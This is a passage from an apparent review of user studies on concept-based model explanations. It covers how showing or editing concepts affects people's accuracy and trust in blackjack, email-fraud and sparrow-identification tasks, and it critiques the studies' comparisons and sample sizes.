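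The researchers also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The eight groups of 13 people differed in the model's accuracy and the kind of explanation. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

Seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with the more accurate model, and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with the less accurate one. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Players agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of the moves where they used the sliders and on 77.1 per cent of the others, but using the sliders did not significantly improve their accuracy.

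These results differ from those of Koh and colleagues, who had a program make the corrections. People's changes often made the concept values more accurate but usually did not improve the model's final answer, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models and the participants weighted the concepts differently.

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of concept bottlenecks as decision aids, with 705 participants in two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of the ten.

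The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions: no help, the model's answer, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts they could edit. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |
| Model on its own | 80 | 80 |

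On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, while those who received only the model's answer did not. But the three groups with help did not differ significantly from each other, so the results show that a model with concepts helps, not that the concepts add anything to the answer alone. The best groups were only about three percentage points more accurate than someone who accepted every answer from the model.

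People used the editing feature much as its designers intended, changing wrong concepts more often than correct ones. On sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. On emails, they changed 22 per cent and 9 per cent. On sparrows, they were right 88 per cent of the time when they edited something and 79 per cent when they didn't. On emails, editing made no significant difference to their accuracy.

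About 35 per cent of the people who could edit the sparrow concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86 per cent, which is significantly better than the 79 per cent for people given only the answer. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, but this comparison introduces *self-selection* because it excludes the less engaged people from only one group. The reported figures imply that the people who never edited were right about 77 per cent of the time. The group that received only the answer probably contained similar people, and its accuracy might also rise without them.

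Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails. That result rules out the idea that people who edit are better at everything. Still, effort may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails, which people read every day. A fairer test would require one randomly chosen group to check and correct the concepts, and keep everyone in the results.

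Bogani and colleagues also review an experiment by Das and colleagues (2023), who used concept explanations to teach people two games. Players did better in an unaided round after the explanations than in one before them. That is closer to what Merlin's users wanted, but each condition had only 15 people.

### Trusting the model at the right times

Higher trust is useful only if it depends on whether the model is right. In *HIVE*, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for a bird, each with its explanation, they picked the correct one about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The explanations were heat maps and prototypes, but a list of attributes can also make a wrong answer sound convincing.

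Panousis and Marcos tested trust in concept lists directly. They showed 50 people 30 images each, along with the concepts a model had used and how much each concept counted for or against the model's answer. Participants used this information to judge whether the answer was right. Each model's trust score was the average of these judgements.

Trust rose with the share of displayed concepts that were correct, with a correlation of 0.94. Its correlation with the models' accuracy was −0.47, which was not significant. The significance levels imply only eight models, so a single unusual one could change these figures considerably. Panousis and Marcos take the results as support for models with correct concepts, but the results also suggest that people may trust a model with correct concepts more than one with correct answers.

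The email experiment gives the best evidence that concepts can protect people from a model's mistakes. Each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong. On those emails, people who saw the model's concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only its answer (p = 0.047).

The sparrow experiment did not repeat this result. When the model was wrong, people who could edit the concepts were right 60 per cent of the time. Judging from the overall figures, the rate was about 50 per cent for people who could only look at the concepts, 55 per cent for those who saw only the model's answer and nearly 70 per cent for those without help. None of these differences was significant, but they suggest that any kind of help led some people to give up their own correct answer.

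Editing may also make people more critical of the model. In both experiments, participants who had edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only the answer. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. Some loss of trust may be justified, since the participants who edited concepts had seen the model get individual concepts wrong.

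### Why the results differ

Shortening the list of concepts in an explanation saves people effort but doesn't by itself make the explanation useful. People took longer and missed more as the number of concepts grew, but they predicted the model's answer almost as well with 32 concepts as with 8. Bogani and colleagues used only six and still found no significant advantage over showing the model's answer alone.

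How vague the concepts are probably matters too. People made better judgements after editing concepts such as "striped chest", but not after editing email concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Bogani and colleagues recommend using concepts that are easy to identify, and tasks in which people are unsure of the answer. Their experiments can't separate the effects of these two conditions, because the sparrow task had both clearer concepts and less familiar material. The two tasks were about equally hard for people without help, who scored 73 and 76 per cent.

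When a model detects an attribute that isn't there, the visible mistake can warn the user not to accept a wrong answer. One of Merlin's users would have rejected an identification if the app had reported red feathers that weren't there. But when the answer is correct, a wrong attribute gives people a reason to doubt it. Bogani and colleagues' exploratory analyses are consistent with such a loss of trust. They had checked the labels by hand and chosen photographs in which all six attributes were visible, so a model trained on CUB's usual species labels would probably cause more confusion in practice.

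Many people who are given editing controls don't use them. In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, 29 of the 52 people who had sliders never used them. Getting more people to edit might help, but the randomised comparisons give little reason to expect a large benefit. Accuracy on sparrows was 82 per cent with fixed concepts and 83 per cent with editable ones.

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from what they compare concepts with. Concepts look useful compared with no help, but their advantage shrinks or disappears compared with the model's answer alone, example images or a sorted grid. Small groups make any advantage harder to detect. Even Bogani and colleagues had only about 86 people per condition in the sparrow experiment, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of three or four percentage points over the answer alone.

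Both of their tasks had only two possible answers. With 200 bird species to choose from, people would be less sure of their answers and might gain more from the model's explanations. But they would also need many more attributes to tell the species apart, and participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study missed more than a quarter of the concepts in a picture even when the list had only eight.
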